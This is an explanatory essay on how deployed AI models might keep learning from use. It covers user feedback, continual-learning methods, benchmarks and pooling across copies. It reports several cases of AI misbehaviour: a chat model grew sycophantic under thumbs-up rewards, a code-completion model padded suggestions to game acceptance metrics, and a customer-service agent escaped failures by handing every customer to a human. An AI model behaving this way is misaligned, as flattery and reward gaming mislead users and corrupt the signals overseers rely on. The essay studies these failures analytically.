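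According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the harm came from the ratings.

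OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model generally did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive test results. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

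The A/B test was a poor safeguard because both it and the new reward largely measured whether people liked the answers. A larger test would probably have given the same wrong result with more confidence. The episode also limits the argument that live users expose reward hacks. A programmer notices when the work doesn't get done, but a person whose anger a chatbot has just endorsed may well click thumbs up.

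Acceptance rates have a milder form of the same problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. Programmers will nearly always accept a closing bracket, for example. GitHub now also counts how many suggested characters people accept and then keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of it went too far the other way and favoured long completions padded with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary commentary.

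### Feedback hidden in conversations

Explicit ratings are also rare. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Indirect signs of trouble were much more common. Users repeated their question 10,337 times and rephrased it 4,773 times, but complained outright only 199 times.

The indirect signs are harder to interpret. Someone may share an answer because it was helpful or because they want to complain about it. Models don't interpret these signs reliably. Hong, Zeng and colleagues gave 26 models a set of conversations, half of which had gone badly, and asked them to predict the user's feedback. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time. It recognised 89% of the responses that users liked but only 62% of those they disliked. All 26 models tended to predict that the user was happy.

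Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of users' messages later in a conversation. To test the value of this feedback, they collected responses that users had found fault with and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better ones. They gave it the user's complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. They then trained small models on the new answers.

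Including the complaints in training improved results on easy questions but worsened them on hard ones. In one comparison, with a small model called Vicuna-7B, it raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model had scored before any of this training.

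Learning from praise was not safe either. In one of the two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users were encouraging it to comply.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that feedback is useful and that the usual way of scoring the results hides this. They took 1,000 responses that real users had found fault with and asked two models to improve them, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the fault in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

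They then took the cases where only the answer written with the comment had fixed the fault, and asked another AI model to choose the better answer. When the larger model had written both answers, the judge chose the corrected one only 34% of the time. A company that lets AI judges decide which updates to keep could therefore discard the very improvements it needed users for.

The fix rates on real conversations are less impressive than they look, because an answer had to address the user's comment to count as fixed, which favors a model that has read the comment. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. But in a cleaner test with planted errors, where annotators and automatic verdicts agreed well, comments still raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. So users know things that a strong model can't work out for itself. But the models only revised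 single answers, and the experiment did not test whether training on the comments would improve later ones.

Of the feedback, 47.9% applied to everyone who might make the same request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the correction is useful to that person, but a model that serves everybody shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan.

### A customer-service model that learns without ratings

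Meituan avoided some of these problems at Keeta, its food-delivery service in seven regions, including Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace GPT-5.4 in Keeta's customer service with a smaller in-house model that keeps learning from its own mistakes.

They decided against using satisfaction ratings as a reward because most customers never leave one, and those who do may be angry about a late courier or cold food, whatever the agent did. Instead, an outside frontier model inspects the conversations around the clock. It has access to the dialogue, the results of the agent's tool calls, the state of the order and the company's policy. An independent review must then confirm each failure it flags.

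The next step is to find the cause. If a tool was broken or the policy was unclear, staff fix it and the case does not go into training, so the agent doesn't learn to work around the fault. If the agent made the mistake, the system finds the first wrong decision. The outside model then writes a minimal correction, using only information available to the agent at that moment.

Training uses two copies of the in-house model, a student and a teacher. Both get the same decision to make, but only the teacher gets the diagnosis and the correction. The student writes its own reply, and training shifts its word choices towards the teacher's. The final round used just 280 corrections.

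More common training methods failed on the same 280 examples. A model trained to imitate the corrections ended up issuing tool calls non-stop. Another, trained to prefer each correction to the original mistake, started handing customers to a human straight away. Only 1.88% of its conversations contained a confirmed failure, slightly fewer than for the version Meituan eventually used, because it did so little that could go wrong. But it handled only 15.1% of simulated cases correctly.

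The in-house model went through five rounds of learning between late July and mid-October 2026. Each version was tested on the same 559 simulated cases. In the table, the gain is how many times the number of conversations per bad conversation doubled, and satisfaction is how much higher or lower real customers' satisfaction was than with GPT-5.4 in the same period.

| Version | Bad conversations | Gain in doublings | Simulated cases passed | Satisfaction, in points |
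|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.42% | – | 93.0% | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 4.35% | 0.56 | 93.1% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 4.72% | −0.12 | 94.6% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 4.47% | 0.08 | 95.3% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 4.11% | 0.12 | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 1.97% | 1.06 | 94.1% | +1.7 |

The rate of bad conversations fell by more than two thirds, to less than half of GPT-5.4's 4.60%. By the end, customers were about equally satisfied with the two models. The 1.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

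The last round gained far more than the others, but this does not show that improvement was accelerating. The number of bad conversations fell from 23 to 11, and counts this small are unreliable. The team also tried four variants of the training method in that round, which produced between 10 and 16 bad conversations, and kept the one with the best overall score. Engineers changed the harness between versions as well. The results are better evidence that a company can learn from a live product for several rounds without ruining the model.

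Jiang and colleagues call their method recursive self-improvement, but the model got better at customer service, not at inspecting, correcting or training models. It was also a small model learning from a stronger inspector, so it may simply have been catching up. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to use as an inspector. Besides being stronger, though, the inspector has access to the whole conversation, including how it ended. A model could review its own finished conversations in the same way, but the team avoided this for fear that the model would reinforce its own errors.

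### Where the outcome is plain

Feedback on whether the work succeeded is much stronger when it comes from a test or measurement rather than an opinion. In CARE's simulated cases, a refund counts only if the order records show it, whatever the agent told the customer.

A few verified outcomes can help a model a lot. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory in which an agent records how reliable its sources of advice have proved to be. The agent's answers were clearly more accurate once it had learned the verified outcomes of about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total. Most of the eventual gain came well before it had learned the outcomes of all the questions.

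In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make a general case that a system in live use should never stop learning as long as it keeps receiving a trustworthy reward. Like Sutton, they start from the big world hypothesis. Their main reason is that the world changes, so a frozen system gets worse until somebody retrains it. Demand varies with the seasons, machines wear out, companies revise their goals, and the system's own actions alter what it faces next.

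Besides Cursor Tab, the main example is the ride service Lyft. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that learns from live results which driver to send to which rider. Each match moves a driver and so changes the options for the next match. Lyft compared the new system with the old by switching back and forth between them. The new one helped drivers complete millions of extra rides and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The feedback came from completed rides, which the company records anyway.

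According to the paper, some products lack such feedback. A robot vacuum cleaner is surrounded by sensors in the factory, but in a home it gets sporadic feedback at best, and when it gets no reward it has nothing to learn from.

Lyft's system has to keep learning to keep up with a changing city. This is a good argument for learning after release, but it gives little reason to expect runaway improvement. A system can adapt every day for a year and end up no better at its job, although one that stopped learning would have become worse.

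Later results from live products are similar. On the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, a language model suggests searches to visitors. In a ten-day A/B test reported in *AIGQ* (2026), daily reinforcement learning from clicks raised the rate at which people clicked on the suggestions. In a thirty-day test, the whole system increased orders by 10.3%, but daily learning was only one part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that companies confine reinforcement learning in live systems to narrow components with dense records and frequent feedback, and that the gains are incremental.

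Cursor has also continued, and says it still releases an improved version of Composer several times a day. But Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes the large improvement between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which share the same open base model, to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. Live use may have contributed, but it was apparently not the main cause.

### What happens to the signal over many rounds

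A company that keeps retraining an AI model on its users' behaviour also changes that behaviour. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences in a simplified mathematical model. It assumes that users adapt strategically to the AI and that their prompts obscure what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", doing whatever looks best on the data so far without experimenting to find something better. The AI and its users have the same goal, so conflicting goals can't explain any failure.

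Retraining can still leave the system settled on a mediocre outcome because nobody tries the better one. This has some chance of happening in every case the model covers. In some cases, retraining can also leave the system worse than it was at the start.

A system could get stuck if users stop giving it the tasks it does badly. Suppose an invoice assistant reads scanned receipts badly at first, so the staff stop giving it scans and type in the figures themselves. If the developer retrains it on the typed figures, it never gets the practice it needs to become good at scans. Cursor Tab has a similar problem, because it gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. It can learn that it has become too cautious only if it keeps showing a few suggestions that it predicts programmers will reject.

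Other theoretical work looks at when retraining is safe. *NOVA* (2026) proves that a system which learns only from its own accepted results can lose the chance of making a discovery it could have made at the start. Tying each round of retraining to a fixed base distribution preserves that chance by keeping the system from drifting too far from its starting point. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) considers simple prediction problems in which releasing a model changes the data it will later meet. Retraining finds the best solution if the release only shifts the data's average, but it can miss it under other simple changes. These results don't show how often real products fail in these ways, but they do mean that a company can't assume more rounds of learning will produce a better model, even if its users are honest.

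CARE's figures suggest how quickly corrections can become rarer as a model improves. If its live conversations resembled its simulated ones, an inspector would have found a failure in about one conversation in 16 at first, and in one in 51 after the fifth round. Collecting the same number of corrections would then take about three times as many conversations.

Growing use can make up for this. When Jackson and colleagues wrote about Composer, they were seeing use grow 10- to 100-fold. They also expect better agents to take on longer jobs. Feedback, which now usually comes within an hour, would then arrive every few hours or less often, but users would be judging finished work rather than single edits. Whether a company can learn more each month than it did the month before therefore depends partly on how fast use grows and partly on how much lasting improvement its training can get from each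 lesson.

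## Turning experience into lasting ability

A good correction is of little use unless the model can store it in a form that still helps later, without harming the model's other abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts how work in 1989 on networks that learned one task after another showed that new training could overwrite old knowledge.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks share the same weights. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. If those examples are all English invoices, the model's French can get worse without increasing that error.

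By 2017 researchers had several partial remedies for forgetting. They could mix old examples in with the new ones, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, train the new version to keep giving the old version's answers, or add new units for each new task. AI companies still mix in old data, which protects earlier abilities but makes every update larger. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so making models larger probably won't solve the problem by itself.

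A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. With standard training methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

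Forgetting erases some of the gains from earlier rounds of a feedback loop. Loss of plasticity reduces the gain from every later round, so it could push the feedback ratio below one even if the supply of good experience kept growing. But Dohare and colleagues used networks far smaller than today's language models, so we can't tell from their result how many rounds of updates a large model could take.

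### Notes and skill files

The simplest way to avoid both problems is to leave the weights unchanged and store lessons in notes or in skills, which are often small programs that worked before. This works with the largest models because it requires no access to their weights, but it takes computation to write the files and reread them each time.

An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that kept notes while doing tasks such as growing a plant in a virtual world called ScienceWorld. When it repeated the same task in the same environment, it beat an earlier note-keeping agent, Reflexion, by 23 points. Its notes raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. Further practice, with more notes, added 17 points in new environments and 7 on new tasks. So some lessons carried over, but in a new environment most of the gain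 came from practising there.

A more recent experiment, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), looked at what an agent carries over. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. Over seven runs with three models, the agent wrote 4,786 scripts. When it moved on, it typically kept the rule it had learned, discarded the script that had established it, and wrote a new script. That is encouraging, because a rule should apply more widely than a script. But out-of-date notes made later play worse until the researchers found a fix.

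Even correct notes can hurt an agent's performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, an agent repaired code over 12 rounds with recurring families of tasks. Loading only the skills from the matching family raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the agent that loaded only matching skills scored 0.063 higher than one that used all its skills on every task. It scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so using all skills on every task was slightly worse than never updating memory.

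### Small sets of added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores a lesson in weights but keeps those weights separate from the model's own. Suppose one layer uses a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million numbers. LoRA freezes that table and trains two smaller ones, of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. It then adds their product to the original table. The two smaller tables contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original.

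A company can train an adapter on ordinary data, such as a few thousand corrected invoices. According to Transformer, the adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video. The company can keep one adapter for each customer, and deleting an adapter restores the original model exactly. The technique is already in commercial use. Google, for example, lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

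Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a recipe but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Patel complains that no model's weights yet learn different things for different users. LoRA solves the storage part of this problem by making each update smaller, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of examples the model needs to learn from.

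Ryan Greenblatt thought the data half was also manageable for simple jobs. In a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's transcript and clip-picking problems. The AI could perhaps run the training loop itself, but no company offered this as an easy feature.

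### Fast and slow weights

Other researchers want to change the network itself so that some parts learn quickly and others slowly. They take the idea from the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap between them, while the neocortex changes gradually.

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger core model. The memory network updates its own weights immediately when incoming text differs from its predictions, while the core stays frozen. This needs much less memory than a very large context window, because the memory network stays the same size however much text the model processes.

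Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a hierarchy of layers. Fast layers change immediately in response to new information, while slow layers stay stable to prevent forgetting. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests did not show whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings.

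Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted it was enough. Liu pointed out that people still have to prepare the data and specify which parts should update when. If several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. These designs may work at larger scale, but so far the evidence is more about remembering than about learning a job.

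### Training a model to match itself

On-policy self-distillation updates a model's weights using what the model can learn from one example in its context. The model first acts as the student, attempting a task without help. The same model then acts as the teacher, with extra material in its context, such as an expert's solution. At each word of the student's attempt, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Meituan trained its customer-service model this way.

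Suppose the invoice assistant gives "office supplies" a 70% chance and "IT costs" 20% without seeing the accountant's correction (as the student), but 5% and 90% when it sees the correction (as the teacher). *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method amounts to reinforcement learning in which each word's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. "Office supplies" gets a reward of ln(0.05/0.70), or −2.6, and "IT costs" gets ln(0.90/0.20), or +1.5. So every word of an answer provides feedback, even if nobody rates the answer.

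An "on-policy" student practises on its own attempts, so it learns what to do in the situations its own behaviour leads to, and its weights don't have to move as far. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far two models' word choices had moved from the original model's. The distance was 0.68 for a teacher with an example in its context and 1.26 for a model trained in the ordinary way to imitate the examples. Smaller changes tend to cause less forgetting.

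Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on science questions, then on using software tools, then on medical reasoning. The model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after imitation and 9% after further training on the articles' text alone. A model that could look up the right article scored 91%. On indirect questions that required applying the facts, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the model scored 98% after self-distillation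 and 80% after imitation.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took about four times as long. It did not completely eliminate forgetting. The student also learned odd habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. The method could not easily turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

The benefit of self-distillation depended heavily on model size. With 3 billion weights, the model was such a poor teacher that self-distillation did worse than imitation. Self-distillation beat imitation by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. Few other steps in the loop have direct evidence that a better model learns better. But the experiment compared separate models of different sizes, so it did not show that one round of learning helps a model gain more from the next.

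In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel hopes to use the same method on a long working session. The teacher would be the model at the end of a week's work, with everything it had learned still in context, and the student would be the model that started on Monday. This needs no program to check the outcome, and it avoids training the model to recite the week's transcript. However, once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake and the teacher's feedback becomes less useful. Patel suggests that the teacher could rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

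The more serious difficulty is that the teacher may have learned the wrong thing. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert examples and left noisy examples and users' conversations for future work. Meituan's customer-service model comes closer to real use, but it learned from 280 corrections written by a stronger outside model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that self-distillation can replace a stronger teacher, but that building and checking a useful self-teacher still takes resources.

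### Practice in simulations

If a week of work provides too little experience, the model might create more. Patel calls this "dreaming". The model would write a simulation of the work it has seen, practise in it, and use reinforcement learning to store in its weights whatever succeeded. Anthropic uses "dreaming" for a different process, which tidies an agent's memory files.

An invoice assistant could generate ten thousand invoices like those it handled during the week, with the same suppliers and the same pitfalls, and practise until it filed them correctly. This would change the model's weights using only a little real experience, but it would probably take a great deal of computation. Patel imagines a command that would use huge amounts of computing power to build a "video game version" of the user's world and train the model in it.

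The best precedent for learning from simulated practice comes from games. Patel thinks that a system called EfficientZero, given two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, would probably beat a person who had also played for two hours. For each real step, it plays dozens of simulated ones. But an Atari game has a small, fixed set of rules, while an accounts department has to deal with suppliers who change their prices and managers who revise their decisions. If a simulation got these wrong, the model would practice for a job that differed from the real one. In his 2025 essay, Patel wrote that a model which built its own practice problems "just sounds really hard", and in 2026 he still calls the idea speculative.

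Dreaming could strengthen the feedback loop in a way the other methods don't. A better model could write a more accurate simulation, which would give it better practice and improve it further. But the simulation can contain only what the model has noticed or can infer, so the model would still have to get new facts about the office from the office itself.

### Two calculations about sample efficiency

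How fast learning after release could become depends heavily on sample efficiency. Two calculations have shaped the debate.

The first is Patel's comparison of how much Llama 3 70B stores per token in a session and in training. The model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in a session, 35 million times the 0.075 bits per token that its weights hold from training. He gets the smaller figure by dividing the total size of the weights, 70 billion at 16 bits each, by the 15 trillion tokens in the training data.

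The model computes those 320 kilobytes from the text and its own fixed weights, so they contain nothing about the session that the text doesn't. It therefore doesn't learn 35 million times as much from a token in its context. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and 17 bits are enough to record one choice. Counting only those bits, the gap is about 230-fold. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds intermediate results for reuse.

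The 0.075-bit figure is an average over trillions of tokens, many of them repetitive, so it is not a limit on what training can extract from a single document. The model that learned about natural disasters retained a good deal from 200,000 tokens of articles, though the questions and answers used to train it were about five times as long. To measure the difference in sample efficiency, researchers would instead have to count how many examples a model needs to reach the same level of skill by each method.

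Greenblatt calculated what would happen if the problem were solved. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, or roughly 300 trillion a second for 30 years. He expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ operations to train a single model. If an AI learned as much from each experience as a person does, with no more computation, one such training run would provide enough computation for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. A run a tenth of that size would be enough for 330. Greenblatt concluded that such systems would be vastly superhuman almost immediately.

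The argument is conditional, and it is useful mainly for ruling out the view that AI will learn as efficiently as people, with the same amount of computation, and then level off at about the ability of a good human colleague. Anyone who holds that view has to explain why the other 3,299 lifetimes of experience wouldn't make the AI far more capable. Greenblatt also inferred that if AI systems reach human sample efficiency without becoming vastly superhuman, they must be using much more computation for each experience than a person does.

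But the calculation is not evidence that either condition will be met. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by orders of magnitude. If the true figure were a hundred times Greenblatt's, the same training run would equal only 33 lifetimes of brain computation.

Computation is also different from experience. A student with 3,300 lifetimes but only one library would learn much less than 3,300 times as much from it as in one lifetime. The calculation also describes the size of a jump, not whether each round of learning would make the next one larger.

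Greenblatt thought AI could become very powerful without learning as efficiently as people. He expected developers to work around the problem by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback was scarce, and sharing what one model learned among many copies. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as well as the best human learners. If so, poor sample efficiency would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

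### Do agents learn from one job to the next?

Until 2026, researchers mostly designed their own tests of continual learning in language models, so their results were hard to compare. Three benchmarks from that year test agents on sequences of connected tasks. All three keep the models' weights fixed, so they measure learning through context and notes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of tasks in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can learn only by doing the tasks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing column names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so the agent also has to discard some of what it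 has learned.

A strong model might do well on all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with its memory wiped before every question. The normalised gain is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the most the system could have gained. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a normalised gain of 15/60, or 25%.

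The simplest way to give a model memory is to keep its whole history in context. The table compares this with software designed to manage memory, for the models that Asawa and colleagues tested with both. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
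| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (extracts and retrieves facts) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (keeps a playbook of lessons) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

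Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. It had the top score and won most of the comparisons, but Mem0 matched it on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad may have done better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sequences were also only tens of tasks long. Keeping the whole history works well while it fits in the context window, but the history of a year of office work wouldn't fit.

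With the best system, the gains were clear in sales forecasting and in a task about mapping radio channels, but minimal in poker, software engineering and the study of disease outbreaks. Agents often adopted an early pattern that turned out to be wrong and kept relying on it despite feedback. Parth Asawa said in *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview published by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, that some models struggled to revise their picture of the database even when told it had changed.

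A feedback loop depends partly on whether better models also gain more from experience. Among systems that kept the whole history, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, far more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, probably less than the cheaper Sonnet. But Asawa said that Anthropic's later Fable model, which managed its own notes, outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet. Developers therefore seem able to improve learning ability, but it doesn't rise automatically with a model's other abilities.

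Asawa expects memory software to lose many of these faults during 2026. He thinks changing the model's weights is more promising in the longer run, because it would also alter how the model explores and what it predicts. His benchmark has not yet tested this.

The largest of the three benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam*, has 120 jobs written by more than 50 professionals. Each job has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one job, a chip team asks which bug fixes in a newer version of its processor design affect its own chips. In later levels, the agent uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check security and finally write warnings for customers.

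The developers tested 17 combinations of 11 models and different harnesses, which kept their notes from one job to the next. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt after a failure, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 jobs. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, running in Codex, each passed 33.2% under the same conditions. The median improvement from the second attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

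That improvement measures how well agents revise their work, and much of it might have occurred without any lasting memory. The developers say the way to isolate what the agents retained is to repeat the exam with their memory wiped before each job, but unlike Asawa and colleagues, they did not run that comparison.

The low scores at later levels are not clear evidence of poor learning either. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. An agent that learned nothing but got each item right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass the first level in about 68% of jobs and complete all five in about 7%. The actual medians, with second attempts, were 62.5% and 8.3%.

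*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether lessons carry over. It compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. One was designed so that pieces of earlier solutions would be useful later, while the other, called naive, was not designed this way. The first kind showed clear differences between memory designs. In the naive sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse.

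*ContinualSkillBench* reports somewhat more hopeful results. Its agents worked through 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, and doing them in sequence generally improved performance, although the size of the gain varied greatly between models and fields. Together, these results suggest that today's agents can learn a fair amount about a particular database or office, but that much less of what they learn helps them elsewhere. This limits how much thousands of copies could gain by sharing their notes, unless something can separate the general lessons from the local ones.

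## Pooling what many copies learn

Copies of an AI model start with identical weights, so a developer could in principle combine what all of them learn and give the result to each. An accountant, by contrast, can tell a new colleague which suppliers tend to send the same invoice twice, but she can't copy ten years of experience into his head. Patel suggested in 2025 that, because of this pooling, a single AI might in effect learn every job at once. Pooling could also create a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose added experience improves the model further.

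### Patel's case against a runaway

By the end of that year, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expected continual learning to be the main source of improvement once AI reached human level. He described a version of the loop that the AI researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him. Specialised agents would do different jobs, then bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb them in batches.

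Patel still doubted that the first company to make this work would gain a decisive lead. He expected continual learning to arrive in parts, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed that a model could learn from examples in its context, but developers were still improving that ability years later. He predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to work out each partial advance by using the product, then copy it and improve it slightly. He conceded that if a complete solution appeared all at once, its owner would win outright.

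Patel also pointed out that earlier data advantages, such as chat companies' records of how people used their products, had done little to reduce competition. The three leading companies kept changing places every month or so. He wasn't sure why, but he suspected that staff moves, rumours or reverse engineering erased each lead.

Patel's remaining argument was that adding copies would bring diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next thousand would learn less. The millionth might encounter nothing important that the others had missed. He suggested that the returns might follow a power law in the number of copies.

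Most of these arguments concern whether one company would pull ahead of the others. If five companies keep copying one another, none gets a lasting lead, but all five could still improve faster and faster. Whether there is a runaway in the strict sense depends much more on diminishing returns, which would slow all five, than on the other arguments.

### What the tail decides

Difficult jobs involve many different rare problems, so even the millionth copy may encounter something new. Rare problems can also matter more than their frequency suggests. Suppose an office handles 100 invoices a month, and 1% of invoices involve a problem the assistant has never encountered. At least one such invoice will arrive in 63% of months, so the office still needs an accountant who can deal with it. If the share falls to 0.1%, this will happen in fewer than 10% of months.

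We can estimate how much the tail matters with a simple model. The problems in a job are numbered from most common to rarest, and the frequency of problem *k* is proportional to *k* to the power −*s*, with *s* above 1. A smaller *s* means a longer tail. If all the copies together handle *N* tasks, they can expect to meet problem *k* a number of times proportional to *N* divided by *k* to the power *s*. If a problem counts as met when that expected number is at least one, the number of different problems met grows as *N* to the power 1/*s*. With a thousand times as many copies, the pool meets about 32 times as many problems if *s* is 2, and about 530 times as many if *s* is 1.1.

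Adding copies reduces mistakes less when the tail is long. The pool learns far more lessons, which seems to support the long-tail reply, but each lesson applies to very few tasks. If the pooled model fails only at problems that none of its copies has met, the share of tasks it fails falls as *N* to the power −(1 − 1/*s*). At *s* = 2, a thousandfold increase in copies cuts mistakes by a factor of 32, so the number of tasks per mistake doubles five times. At *s* = 1.1, the same increase cuts mistakes by a factor of only 1.9, so the number of tasks per mistake does not quite double.

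| *s* | Problems met with 1,000 times the copies | Tasks per mistake with 1,000 times the copies | Experience needed to double tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 times as many | 32 times as many | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 100 times as many | 10 times as many | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 530 times as many | 1.9 times as many | 2,048 times as much |

The last column also gives the condition for a runaway. At *s* = 2, each doubling in tasks per mistake has to more than quadruple people's use of the model. If use exactly quadruples, the model improves at a steady exponential rate, and if it rises less, the feedback ratio stays below one. At *s* = 1.1, use would have to rise more than two-thousandfold for each doubling. Such growth in use also could not last, because there is only so much work to give the model. A long tail therefore keeps experience from running out but makes a runaway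 through this loop harder.

Real exponents vary a lot. Writing about the "long tail" in online activity, Nielsen uses 0.871 for book sales on Amazon in 2003 and 1.7 for contributions to Wikipedia. Amazon just falls into the range where the many obscure items dominate, while a few contributors dominate on Wikipedia. He attributes the difference to design decisions about how people find things and contribute. The exponent for an AI consultant may likewise depend on which tasks clients give it.

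The model leaves out generalisation. If one lesson about currency conversion helps with fifty rare kinds of invoice, the copies don't need to encounter all fifty between them. The tail of rare cases then matters less, and so does the number of copies.

### Problems met and problems learned

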